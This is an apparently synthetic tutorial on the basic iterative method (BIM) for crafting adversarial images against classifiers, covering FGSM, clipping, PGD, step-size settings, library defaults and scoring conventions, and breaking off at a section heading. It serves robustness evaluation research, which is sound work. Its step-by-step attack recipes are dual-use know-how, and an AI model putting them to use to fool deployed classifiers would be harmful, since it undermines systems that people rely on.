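# The basic iterative method (BIM) as a baseline for adversarial attacks

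## Adversarial examples and how attacks on them are scored

The basic iterative method (BIM) is an algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are images deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as an extension of an older single-step attack. BIM takes many small steps instead, recalculating the direction in which to change each pixel before each step. Later papers often call it the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Researchers now use BIM mostly as a baseline, and anyone who proposes a new attack, or a model meant to withstand attacks, is likely to compare it with BIM or a close relative. The value of such a comparison depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how successes are counted.

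### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier takes an image, x, and returns a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses a network of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to turn the pixel values into probabilities.

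Training needs a measure of how badly the model did on an image, and for classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss:

J(x, y) = −log p(y|x)

Here y is the true class and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves the weights against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, computes both gradients.

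An attack can raise the loss without making the classifier's answer wrong. The answer must be right while the true class has more than half the probability (a loss below 0.69), and it can stay right at a much higher loss if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other classes. Gradient attacks optimize the loss because it has a usable slope, which a simple right-or-wrong result lacks. Kurakin and colleagues therefore warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

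### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a statement of what it is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call that statement the threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It covers the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals.

The attacker is limited by a budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. If x is the original image, the changed image x′ must satisfy |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. The largest of these differences is the L∞ norm of the change, so ε is called an L∞ budget. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, so the permitted images fill a box centred on the original. On the 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 8 allows a change of eight brightness levels up or down; papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues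 kept most of their experiments to ε ≤ 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Real attackers have no reason to stay inside such a box. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that withstands attacks inside the box may still fail under those conditions.

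A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, so they make the images using a different model, called a surrogate, and then try them on the target, hoping that both models share the weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences in the white-box setting, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands one who knows less.

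An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as a success, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. BIM in its plain form is untargeted. The distinction matters more on datasets with very similar classes. ImageNet, the large photograph collection that Kurakin and colleagues used, has separate classes for several breeds of sled dog, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the model's answer from one breed to another. They therefore added a targeted variant of BIM that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which for a picture of a dog might be an aeroplane.

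### The fast gradient sign method

BIM extends the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM computes the change within the perturbation budget that would raise the loss most if the loss were a linear function of the pixels.

Write η for the change and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To first order,

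J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The budget limits each ηᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε; if it is negative, ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Take three pixels with slopes 0.20, −0.05 and 0.01 and a budget of 8. FGSM moves them by +8, −8 and +8, and the predicted rise is 8 × 0.26 = 2.08. The third pixel hardly matters, yet it moves as far as the first, because under this budget there is no saving in moving it less.

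The same sum explains why such small changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the output of a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m shifts by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, which is large in most images, while the budget per pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

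For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method also worked on deep networks. In their best-known example, changing pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

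Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Later measurements count against the strong form of that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines from an image and found them much less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. A clean image and its FGSM version also lay in different linear pieces of the network's function.

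FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves the full distance ε based on that gradient alone. If the slope changes sign along the way, some pixels end up shifted in the wrong direction for the attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) raises a related problem, that a step of fixed length leaves much of the box unexplored.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM fooled a ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images made for it, while BIM fooled it on 99.6% using ten steps of 1.6/255. The fifty-point gap comes from gradient signs that changed between steps. If they had stayed the same, BIM's ten small steps would have added up to FGSM's single large one.

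A model trained to resist FGSM can appear more robust at a larger attack budget than at a smaller one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM at a range of budgets to attack a model trained on FGSM images with one fixed budget. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The model cannot be safer at the larger budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 6/255 may also change it by only 2/255. The larger FGSM step went past the smaller changes that fooled the model. Teymourian and colleagues note that in such failures, accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on clean images, while a multi-step attack reduces accuracy to nearly zero.

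### Two ways to score an attack

Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers on attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. The success rate is sometimes 100% minus the robust accuracy, depending on whether it includes images that the model already got wrong before the attack.

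Suppose a model classifies eight of ten clean images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify six of those eight, and attack B makes it misclassify seven. The two images it already misclassified stay misclassified.

| | Robust accuracy | Success rate, eight images | Success rate, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the images | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Attack A | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Attack B | 10% | 87.5% | 90% |

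If all ten images are counted, an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 20%, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 12.5 points to 10. Neither convention is wrong, but readers need to know which one each paper follows before they can compare figures. The distortion is worst for weak attacks and inaccurate models, where the model's existing errors make up much of the score.

Papers differ on whether to count images that the model misclassified before the attack, as Carlini and colleagues observe. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) regard an adversarial example as meaningful only if the model classified the original correctly. The success-rate formula in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues divides the number of wrong answers by the number of adversarial images, and doesn't account for whether the target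 model classified the clean images correctly. Kurakin and colleagues used two denominators in one paper. They computed accuracy over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For their "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photographing, they counted only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

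### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Strictly, an image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model correctly classifies every image in the box around it. The box contains too many images to check one by one. With a budget of 8 and whole-number pixels, each of the 150,528 values in a modest photograph can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to 17^150,528 combinations. An attack searches this box by checking only a handful of images.

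If the search finds an altered image that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust on the original image. If it finds none, nobody knows whether a different attack would have succeeded, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *New CleverHans Feature*. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) treats this ambiguity as the critical issue in testing defences, because a robust model and a poor attack can produce the same score. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower that bound.

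Measured robust accuracy can be well above the true value even when researchers regard the attack as strong. Doldo and colleagues tested a defended model on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The model had a robust accuracy of 56.48% under Auto-PGD, an attack that adapts its step size. A fixed-step attack that started from the clean image, which is BIM under another name, lowered the figure to 45.02%. Testing with Auto-PGD alone would therefore have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 11 points, and possibly more, because 45.02% is itself only an upper bound.

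Several attacks together give a tighter bound than the best of them alone if the evaluator combines them image by image. Goodfellow illustrates this with two images and two attacks. The first attack fools the model only on the first image, and the second only on the second. Each attack gives the model an error rate of 50%, so a table that reports only the strongest attack also shows 50%. But an attacker can choose the attack that works on each image, so the true error rate is 100%.

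A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a given image, and the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but add that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally infeasible, and that a proof covers only the particular images it was made for. Most published robustness figures are therefore based on attacks.

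### What a baseline is for

A 90% success rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have been easy to fool or the budget large. Researchers therefore compare a new attack with a baseline, a known method run with the same model, images, budget and scoring rule, so that any difference in success rate is due to what is new in the attack. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework and found that some did not beat established baselines, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair.

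In a paper on defences, the baseline attack has a different purpose. It must be strong enough that withstanding it is evidence of robustness. FGSM is a poor choice because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, its inventors designed it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to test robustness, and many defences stop it almost completely.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether a new attack looks like an improvement. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and BIM fooled it on 99.6%. A new attack that fooled it on 90% would look much stronger than FGSM but weaker than BIM.

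## The update rule step by step

BIM repeats FGSM's step at a smaller size. The attacker supplies a clean image x, its true class y, a budget ε, a step size α smaller than ε, and a number of steps T.

### The algorithm

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Pass the current image through the classifier, compute the loss, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Add α to each pixel value with a positive gradient and subtract α from each one with a negative gradient.
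4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 255, return it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Go back to 2, and stop after T rounds.

In symbols,

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

The gradient here belongs to the current image xₜ, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at x. The clipping operation works on each pixel value separately:

Clip{x′}ᵢ = min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

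The inner part of the formula raises any value that has fallen too low, and the outer part lowers any value that has risen too high. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. If a step takes the second value to 257, the formula returns 255.

Clipping applies the budget to the total change from the original image, so a pixel can move back and forth within its range. Because BIM clips after every step instead of once at the end, it computes each gradient at an image the attacker would be allowed to use. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, point out that the clipping formula is a projection, which means it returns the permitted image closest to the one the step produced. The projection takes little computation because the limits apply to each value separately, so the closest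 permitted image has the closest permitted value at every pixel.

Some versions set α = ε/T, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) does. They don't need to clip to the budget, because T steps of that size cannot add up to more than ε. However, a pixel that steps backwards even once ends at least 2α short of the edge of the budget, with no spare steps to make up the distance. These versions still have to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

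Each step requires one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. BIM takes T steps, so it needs T times as many passes as FGSM, which takes one. For 50,000 images, 20 steps of BIM require a million of each pass, compared with 50,000 of each for FGSM. An attacker can process many images at once but must run the steps for each image in order, because each gradient depends on where the previous step ended.

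The forward pass also shows the classifier's current prediction, so the attacker can stop as soon as it is wrong, which often happens early. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, and the attack needed a median of three steps. After three steps, no pixel can have changed by more than 3/255, or three quarters of the budget.

BIM needs only a loss with a usable gradient, so it can be applied to models other than classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers have also used it against segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel.

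### Why BIM gains nothing on a linear loss

If the loss is linear in the pixels, its gradient g is the same at every image, and BIM moves each pixel in the same direction at every step. After t steps, pixel i has moved a distance tα, or ε if clipping has already stopped it, so its total change is

dᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · min(tα, ε)

Once Tα is at least ε, the minimum equals ε for every pixel, so the final image is x + ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM image. Both methods leave a pixel with zero slope unchanged, and both stop a pixel close to 0 or 255 at that limit, provided that FGSM also clips its result. If Tα is less than ε, BIM returns the FGSM image for the smaller budget Tα.

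The proof uses linearity only to keep the gradient signs fixed, so it also covers a curved loss as long as those signs don't change along BIM's path. Logistic regression is an example, because the sign of the gradient at each pixel depends only on the true class and the sign of that pixel's weight. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM already finds the worst image in the box for such a model, so BIM would compute T gradients to reach an image that FGSM finds with one.

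If BIM has enough steps to reach the edge but ends at a different image from FGSM, at least one pixel's slope must have reached zero or changed sign on the way. BIM's advantage over FGSM therefore comes from the curvature of the loss. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that the linear assumption behind FGSM may fail when the distortion is large, and that FGSM then "underfits" the model.

Shorter steps help because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the maximum error of the approximation grows with the square of the distance. Splitting one step of ε into T steps of ε/T therefore divides the maximum error per step by T², and the maximum total error over all T steps by T.

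Each BIM step is a small FGSM step, which is the best move within distance α only if the loss is linear over that distance. BIM therefore still relies on a linear approximation, but over a much shorter range than FGSM does. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a second 2016 paper by BIM's inventors (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio), states that iterative methods typically do not rely on any approximation of the model, which is slightly too strong for BIM.

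### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels and a budget of 8. The pixels change by d₁ and d₂, and the loss rises by

G = 6d₁ − d₁² + 2d₂

In this example, both pixels start far enough from 0 and 255 that those limits don't matter. The slopes are 6 − 2d₁ for the first pixel and 2 for the second. Increasing the first pixel therefore helps the attack until d₁ reaches 3, and increasing it further works against the attack. Increasing the second pixel helps all the way to the edge of the budget.

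At the clean image the slopes are 6 and 2. Both are positive, so FGSM moves to (8, 8). The linear approximation gives a gain of 6 × 8 + 2 × 8 = 64, but the actual gain is 48 − 64 + 16 = 0. The first pixel moves so far past its best value that its contribution of −16 cancels the second pixel's contribution of 16. With half the budget, FGSM would have moved to (4, 4) and gained 16.

BIM with α = 2 takes this path:

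| Step | Slopes before the step | Position after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2 | (2, 2) | 12 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | (4, 4) | 16 |
| 3 | −2, 2 | (2, 6) | 20 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | (4, 8) | 24 |
| 5 | −2, 2 | (2, 8), clipped from (2, 10) | 24 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | (4, 8), clipped from (4, 10) | 24 |

BIM moves in the same direction as FGSM for its first two steps. At (4, 4), the slope for the first pixel has turned negative, so BIM lowers that pixel to 2 while continuing to raise the second. The linear forecasts for the first four steps total 40, but the actual gain is 24. The total error is therefore 16, a quarter of FGSM's error of 64, as expected when one step is split into four.

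Clipping first takes effect at step 5, when the update would otherwise move the second pixel from 8 to 10. It never affects the first pixel, which reverses direction because of its slope and stays well inside the budget.

From step 4 onwards, BIM alternates between (4, 8) and (2, 8). The best value for the first pixel is 3, but steps of 2 from 0 can only reach even numbers. The two positions are equally good here. If the first slope were 5 − 2d₁ instead, the best value would be 2.5, and BIM would alternate between gains of 22 and 20. Its final result would then depend on whether T was odd or even.

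With α = 1, BIM moves through (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (3, 3). The first slope is then zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the first pixel stops changing. The second pixel continues to 8, so BIM reaches (3, 8) after eight steps, with a gain of 25, the largest possible within the budget. After four steps it has reached only (3, 4), with a gain of 17, while the larger step size gains 24 in four steps. A small α is more precise, but it gives a larger gain only if T is large enough.

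### Why a fixed step can fail to settle

The alternation comes from taking the sign. Tao and colleagues describe BIM as ordinary gradient ascent with an unusual rule for the step size. Gradient ascent moves each pixel in proportion to its slope. BIM in effect divides each slope by its own size first:

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

In ordinary gradient ascent, the steps get smaller near a peak because the slopes get smaller. BIM's steps stay the same length until a slope is exactly zero.

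In the two-pixel example, gradient ascent with a rate of 0.25 takes the first pixel to 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and 2.81, approaching 3. The second pixel moves only 0.5 per step and needs sixteen steps to reach the edge. After four steps the total gain is about 13, compared with 24 for BIM with α = 2. Taking the sign is useful when an attacker can run only a few steps, because pixels with small gradients can still reach the edge of their allowed range.

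Tao and colleagues add that the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply to BIM, even for convex problems, where optimisation theory is most reliable. The two-pixel example is convex, and BIM with α = 2 never converges on it. Their alternative scales each pixel's step using its current and past gradients, and shortens the steps as the attack proceeds.

The same behaviour appears in real networks. BIM has no memory and no randomness, so if it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence from there. Doldo and colleagues used this to stop the attack early. They ran it for up to 1,000 steps per image on twelve defended models and checked for repeats. On four of the five ImageNet models, the search on a typical image that resisted the attack ended within 90 steps. On the fifth, the median was 578 steps. On two of the four CIFAR-100 models, most of the resistant images produced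 no cycle within the limit.

Stopping the attack when an image repeats left robust accuracy unchanged for all twelve models, because the later images only repeat ones that the classifier has already labelled correctly. All the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed lay on the surface of the box. They explain the shortest cycles much as in the two-pixel case, where the loss keeps rising beyond the budget. Clipping holds some pixels at the edge of the box while others jump back and forth across their best value.

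A cycle doesn't hurt the attack if the classifier already misclassifies one of the images in it. It does when the classifier labels all of them correctly but would misclassify an image between them, which a smaller step might find.

### Aiming at the least likely class

Any wrong class counts as a success for plain BIM, but its gradient gives more weight to the wrong classes that the model already rates as more probable. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class j is pⱼ for a wrong class and pⱼ − 1 for the true class, where pⱼ is the probability of class j.

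Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a Siberian husky a probability of 0.60 for husky, 0.39 for Alaskan malamute, and 0.01 for the other 998 ImageNet classes combined. The slope of the loss is −0.40 for the husky score, +0.39 for the malamute score, and 0.01 in total for the remaining scores, so the easiest way to raise the loss is to make the husky look more like a malamute.

Wiyatno and colleagues use this pair of breeds to illustrate the fairly harmless mistakes that BIM's inventors wanted to avoid on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so a high error rate could consist largely of such mistakes.

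The least-likely-class variant chooses its target from the clean image,

y_LL = the class y with the smallest p(y|x)

and keeps that target throughout. It then lowers the loss for the target, which raises the target's probability:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_LL))}

This variant differs from plain BIM only in the label and the minus sign, but the direction of the attack is very different. In the husky example, if the least likely class is an aeroplane, the slope of the loss is almost −1 for the aeroplane score, 0.60 for the husky and 0.39 for the malamute. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the aeroplane score up and both dog scores down, so swapping one breed for the other does little to bring the attack closer to its target. The variant also doesn't need the true label, because the classifier's output determines the target.

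### The 2016 test on Inception v3

The paper that introduced BIM compared FGSM, plain BIM and the least-likely-class variant on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images before its camera experiments. The target was the Inception v3 image classifier, and the perturbation budgets ranged from 2 to 128. Both iterative methods changed each pixel by 1 per step and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the limit of its budget.

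FGSM roughly halved the model's top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then barely changed up to a budget of 32, before falling slowly to almost zero at 128. Plain BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below about 48, but stopped improving as the budget grew. The least-likely-class variant made the model misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

The crossover near 48 happened because FGSM began to destroy the pictures. It moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, and a budget of 128 is half the brightness range. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" reports that even people cannot recognise the results at high budgets. BIM makes finer changes even when the budget is large, because a pixel reverses direction when its gradient changes sign, as the first pixel did in the two-pixel example. FGSM's lead above 48 is poor evidence that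 it searches better, since an image that no longer shows its subject is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

The fixed step size also helps explain why a larger budget added so little. With steps of 1, no pixel can move more than 48 levels in 48 steps. BIM therefore takes the same first 48 steps whether the budget is 48 or 128, and the larger budget helps only if the later steps improve the attack.

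In their second paper, Kurakin and colleagues use the same step size and number of steps and give exact figures for an Inception v3 with standard training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the true class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among its five most likely answers.

| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
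| BIM, top-1 accuracy | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM, top-5 accuracy | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Least likely class, top-1 accuracy | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least likely class, top-5 accuracy | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

FGSM left top-1 accuracy at about 31% to 37% for budgets between 2 and 32, so plain BIM's advantage was modest on this measure. The difference was larger for top-5 accuracy. On a sample of 1,000 images at a budget of 16, the model's top-1 error was 65% under FGSM and 78% under BIM, while its top-5 error was 46% under FGSM and 76% under BIM. When BIM removed the true class from first place, it nearly always removed it from the top five as well, whereas FGSM often left it in the top five.

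The least-likely-class results show that BIM plateaued because its search missed adversarial examples that existed. At a budget of 16, the least-likely-class variant made the model misclassify 99.3% of images, so the box around almost every image contained an adversarial example. Plain BIM searched the same boxes with the same number of steps, but the model still classified 25.9% of images correctly, even though plain BIM had the easier task of finding any wrong answer.

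Dong and colleagues later did not reproduce the plateau. They also attacked an Inception v3 with a budget of 16, using ten steps of 1.6, and BIM succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. They counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, but this cannot account for the difference from the 2016 results, in which the model still classified about a third of such images correctly after BIM. The cause of the plateau remains unclear, but Dong's result shows that BIM's update rule does not make it inevitable on this architecture.

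## One name, several attacks: PGD, step sizes and software defaults

BIM's update rule does not fix the step size, the number of steps or the stopping point. On Inception v3 with a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues ran BIM with 20 steps of size 1, while Dong and colleagues ran it with ten steps of size 1.6. Software libraries add further choices, and some also offer nearly the same algorithm under the name projected gradient descent (PGD).

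### BIM and projected gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a function by moving against its gradient. Projected gradient descent does the same within limits: whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack networks and to train them. They treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

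min over θ of the average of { max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss, and the trainer looks for weights that keep that loss low. FGSM tries to solve the attacker's problem in one step. Mądry and colleagues write that its multi-step version, which is BIM, is "essentially" PGD on the negative loss. The loss is negated because PGD minimizes a function and the attacker wants to maximize the loss. The qualifier "essentially" is needed because textbook PGD follows the gradient itself, while BIM follows only its sign.

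Under an L∞ budget, clipping an image is the same as projecting it onto the permitted region, as Tao and colleagues note. Some papers nevertheless treat the two operations as a difference between BIM and PGD. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), for example, write in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* that PGD projects the image back onto the permitted region "instead of clipping" it as BIM does.

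Tuna and colleagues also mention a real difference. PGD usually adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value before the first step, whereas BIM starts from the clean image. With random starts, an attacker can run the attack several times on one image and keep the best result, but rerunning BIM gives the same result each time.

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to explore the loss inside the box. For each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD.

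Software does not apply the two names consistently. According to the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the PGD function in CleverHans, an early attack library, has the same settings as the BIM function plus a switch for the random start. In version 2.3 of Foolbox, another attack library, the PGD function has no random start unless the user asks for one. Foolbox's documentation page, *Gradient-based attacks*, lists BIM as another name for PGD without a random start. The two Foolbox functions differ by default only in their steps. BIM takes ten steps of 0.05 and PGD takes 40 steps of 0.01, both with an initial budget of 0.3. A table that compares "BIM" with "PGD" using these defaults therefore compares only the number and size of the steps.

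### How far a pixel can travel

The ratio Tα/ε gives a quick check on an attack's settings. It divides the farthest a pixel could move in T steps of size α by the budget ε. Below 1, no pixel can reach the edge of the budget. At exactly 1, a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. The further the ratio is above 1, the more steps a pixel can take in the opposite direction and still reach the edge.

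The table gives common settings on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column shows how many backward steps a pixel can take and still reach the edge.

| Setting | ε | α | T | Tα/ε | Backward steps it can make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BIM papers, at ε = 16 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Transfer attacks, α = ε/T | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Torchattacks default | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| ARES default | 4 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
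| Foolbox default, before its search | 76.5 | 12.75 | 10 | 1.67 | 2 |

Torchattacks and ARES are also libraries of attacks, and their figures come from the published source code.

Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps, T, to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε). They chose this rule by judgement, to let pixels reach the edge of the allowed range while keeping the computation manageable. The two expressions are equal at ε = 16. Below that, Tα/ε is 1.25, apart from any rounding of T. Above it, the rule always gives four more steps than pixels need to reach the edge, and these matter less as ε grows. At ε = 128, the rule gives 132 steps, and Tα/ε is only 1.03.

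Dong and colleagues allow either clipping or setting α = ε/T, and their momentum algorithm uses α = ε/T. The benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues uses the same rule, with ten steps of 1.6 at a budget of 16. If a pixel moves outward in nine of those steps and back in one, it ends 12.8 levels from its original value instead of 16. Under the 2016 setting, which takes 20 steps of 1, a pixel that moves back once is 16 levels away after 18 steps, with two steps left.

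A fifth of that pixel's budget goes unused, but this need not weaken the attack much. The best value for the pixel may lie inside the budget, and Dong and colleagues still fooled Inception v3 on every image with these settings. The unused budget matters more on a model that resists attack, where success may depend on using all of it.

A high Tα/ε does not make an attack precise. Torchattacks and ARES both take steps of a quarter of the budget, so a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in four steps but cannot stop at a value between steps. In the two-pixel example, where the loss rises by 6d₁ − d₁² + 2d₂ and the budget is 8, the largest possible gain is 25. Three of the settings take ten steps at this budget. The 2016 rule uses steps of 1 and gains 25, the transfer rule uses steps of 0.8 and gains 24.96, and the Torchattacks default uses steps of 2 and gains 24. The differences are small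 on such a simple loss, but the description "BIM, ε = 8, ten steps" fits all three, so a paper that reports only this does not identify which one it used.

In Torchattacks, setting the number of steps to 0 is meant to reproduce the original attack. The code then applies the 2016 rule for T but leaves α at 2/255, twice the original step. At a budget of 8/255, the user gets ten steps and a Tα/ε of 2.5 instead of 1.25. Matching the 2016 attack also requires setting α to 1/255.

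IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had another version of BIM, which Petrov and Hospedales (2019) describe in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* as taking steps of ε/T without clipping after each one. In their own experiment, they ran 100 steps of size 1 and clipped the images only at the end, to a range of smaller budgets.

Clipping at the end can give a different result from running BIM with the smaller budget, because the later gradients are computed at images outside the smaller box and may point the wrong way for images inside it. This problem doesn't appear in the two-pixel example because each pixel's slope there depends only on its own value, but in a network each slope can depend on every pixel.

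### Formulas with the wrong step size

Several papers print BIM's formula with ε where α belongs. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks and defences, uses ε for the step and ξ for the clipping limit. Its notation is not consistent, because its definition of clipping uses ξ for the upper limit and ε for the lower one. Its formula for the least-likely-class variant uses ε for both the step and the limit. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024) also uses ε for both in its formula for plain BIM.

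Anyone who programs these formulas as printed gets a poor attack. With α = ε = 8, the two-pixel example goes as follows:

| Step | Slopes before the step | Position after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2 | (8, 8) | 0 |
| 2 | −10, 2 | (0, 8), clipped from (0, 16) | 16 |
| 3 | 6, 2 | (8, 8), clipped from (8, 16) | 0 |
| 4 | −10, 2 | (0, 8), clipped from (0, 16) | 16 |

The first step is FGSM. After that, the attack alternates between gains of 0 and 16 for as long as it runs, while BIM with steps of 2 gains 24. When the step equals the budget, more steps cannot make the search finer, because each pixel can only be at its original value or at an edge of its range, unless it is clipped at 0 or 255.

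Ergezer and colleagues report a case where FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM, the reverse of the usual order. They attacked MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with rendered pictures of five objects. On the 25 pictures used to make the perturbations, at a noise level of 5 in their units, average accuracy was 0.19 under FGSM and 0.57 under BIM. Full-size steps could explain this, because BIM would reach the FGSM image at its first step and then move away from it, but the formula doesn't establish which step size their code used.

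*Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that uses ε as the step size and omits the clipping. If the formula is taken literally, ten steps with ε = 16 could move a pixel by 160 levels, although the paper elsewhere defines ε as the limit on the total change.

Tuna and colleagues have the right step size but add each step to the clean image instead of the current one, so their formula would never move a pixel more than α from its original value. Mądry and colleagues make a subtler slip by writing the gradient at the clean image x instead of at the current image. If every step used the clean image's gradient, enough steps would lead to the FGSM image.

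These errors may not have affected any experiments, since researchers often use a library instead of coding the formula themselves. The code in Torchattacks and ARES takes steps of α from the current image and limits the total change to ε.

### Stopping early or running to the end

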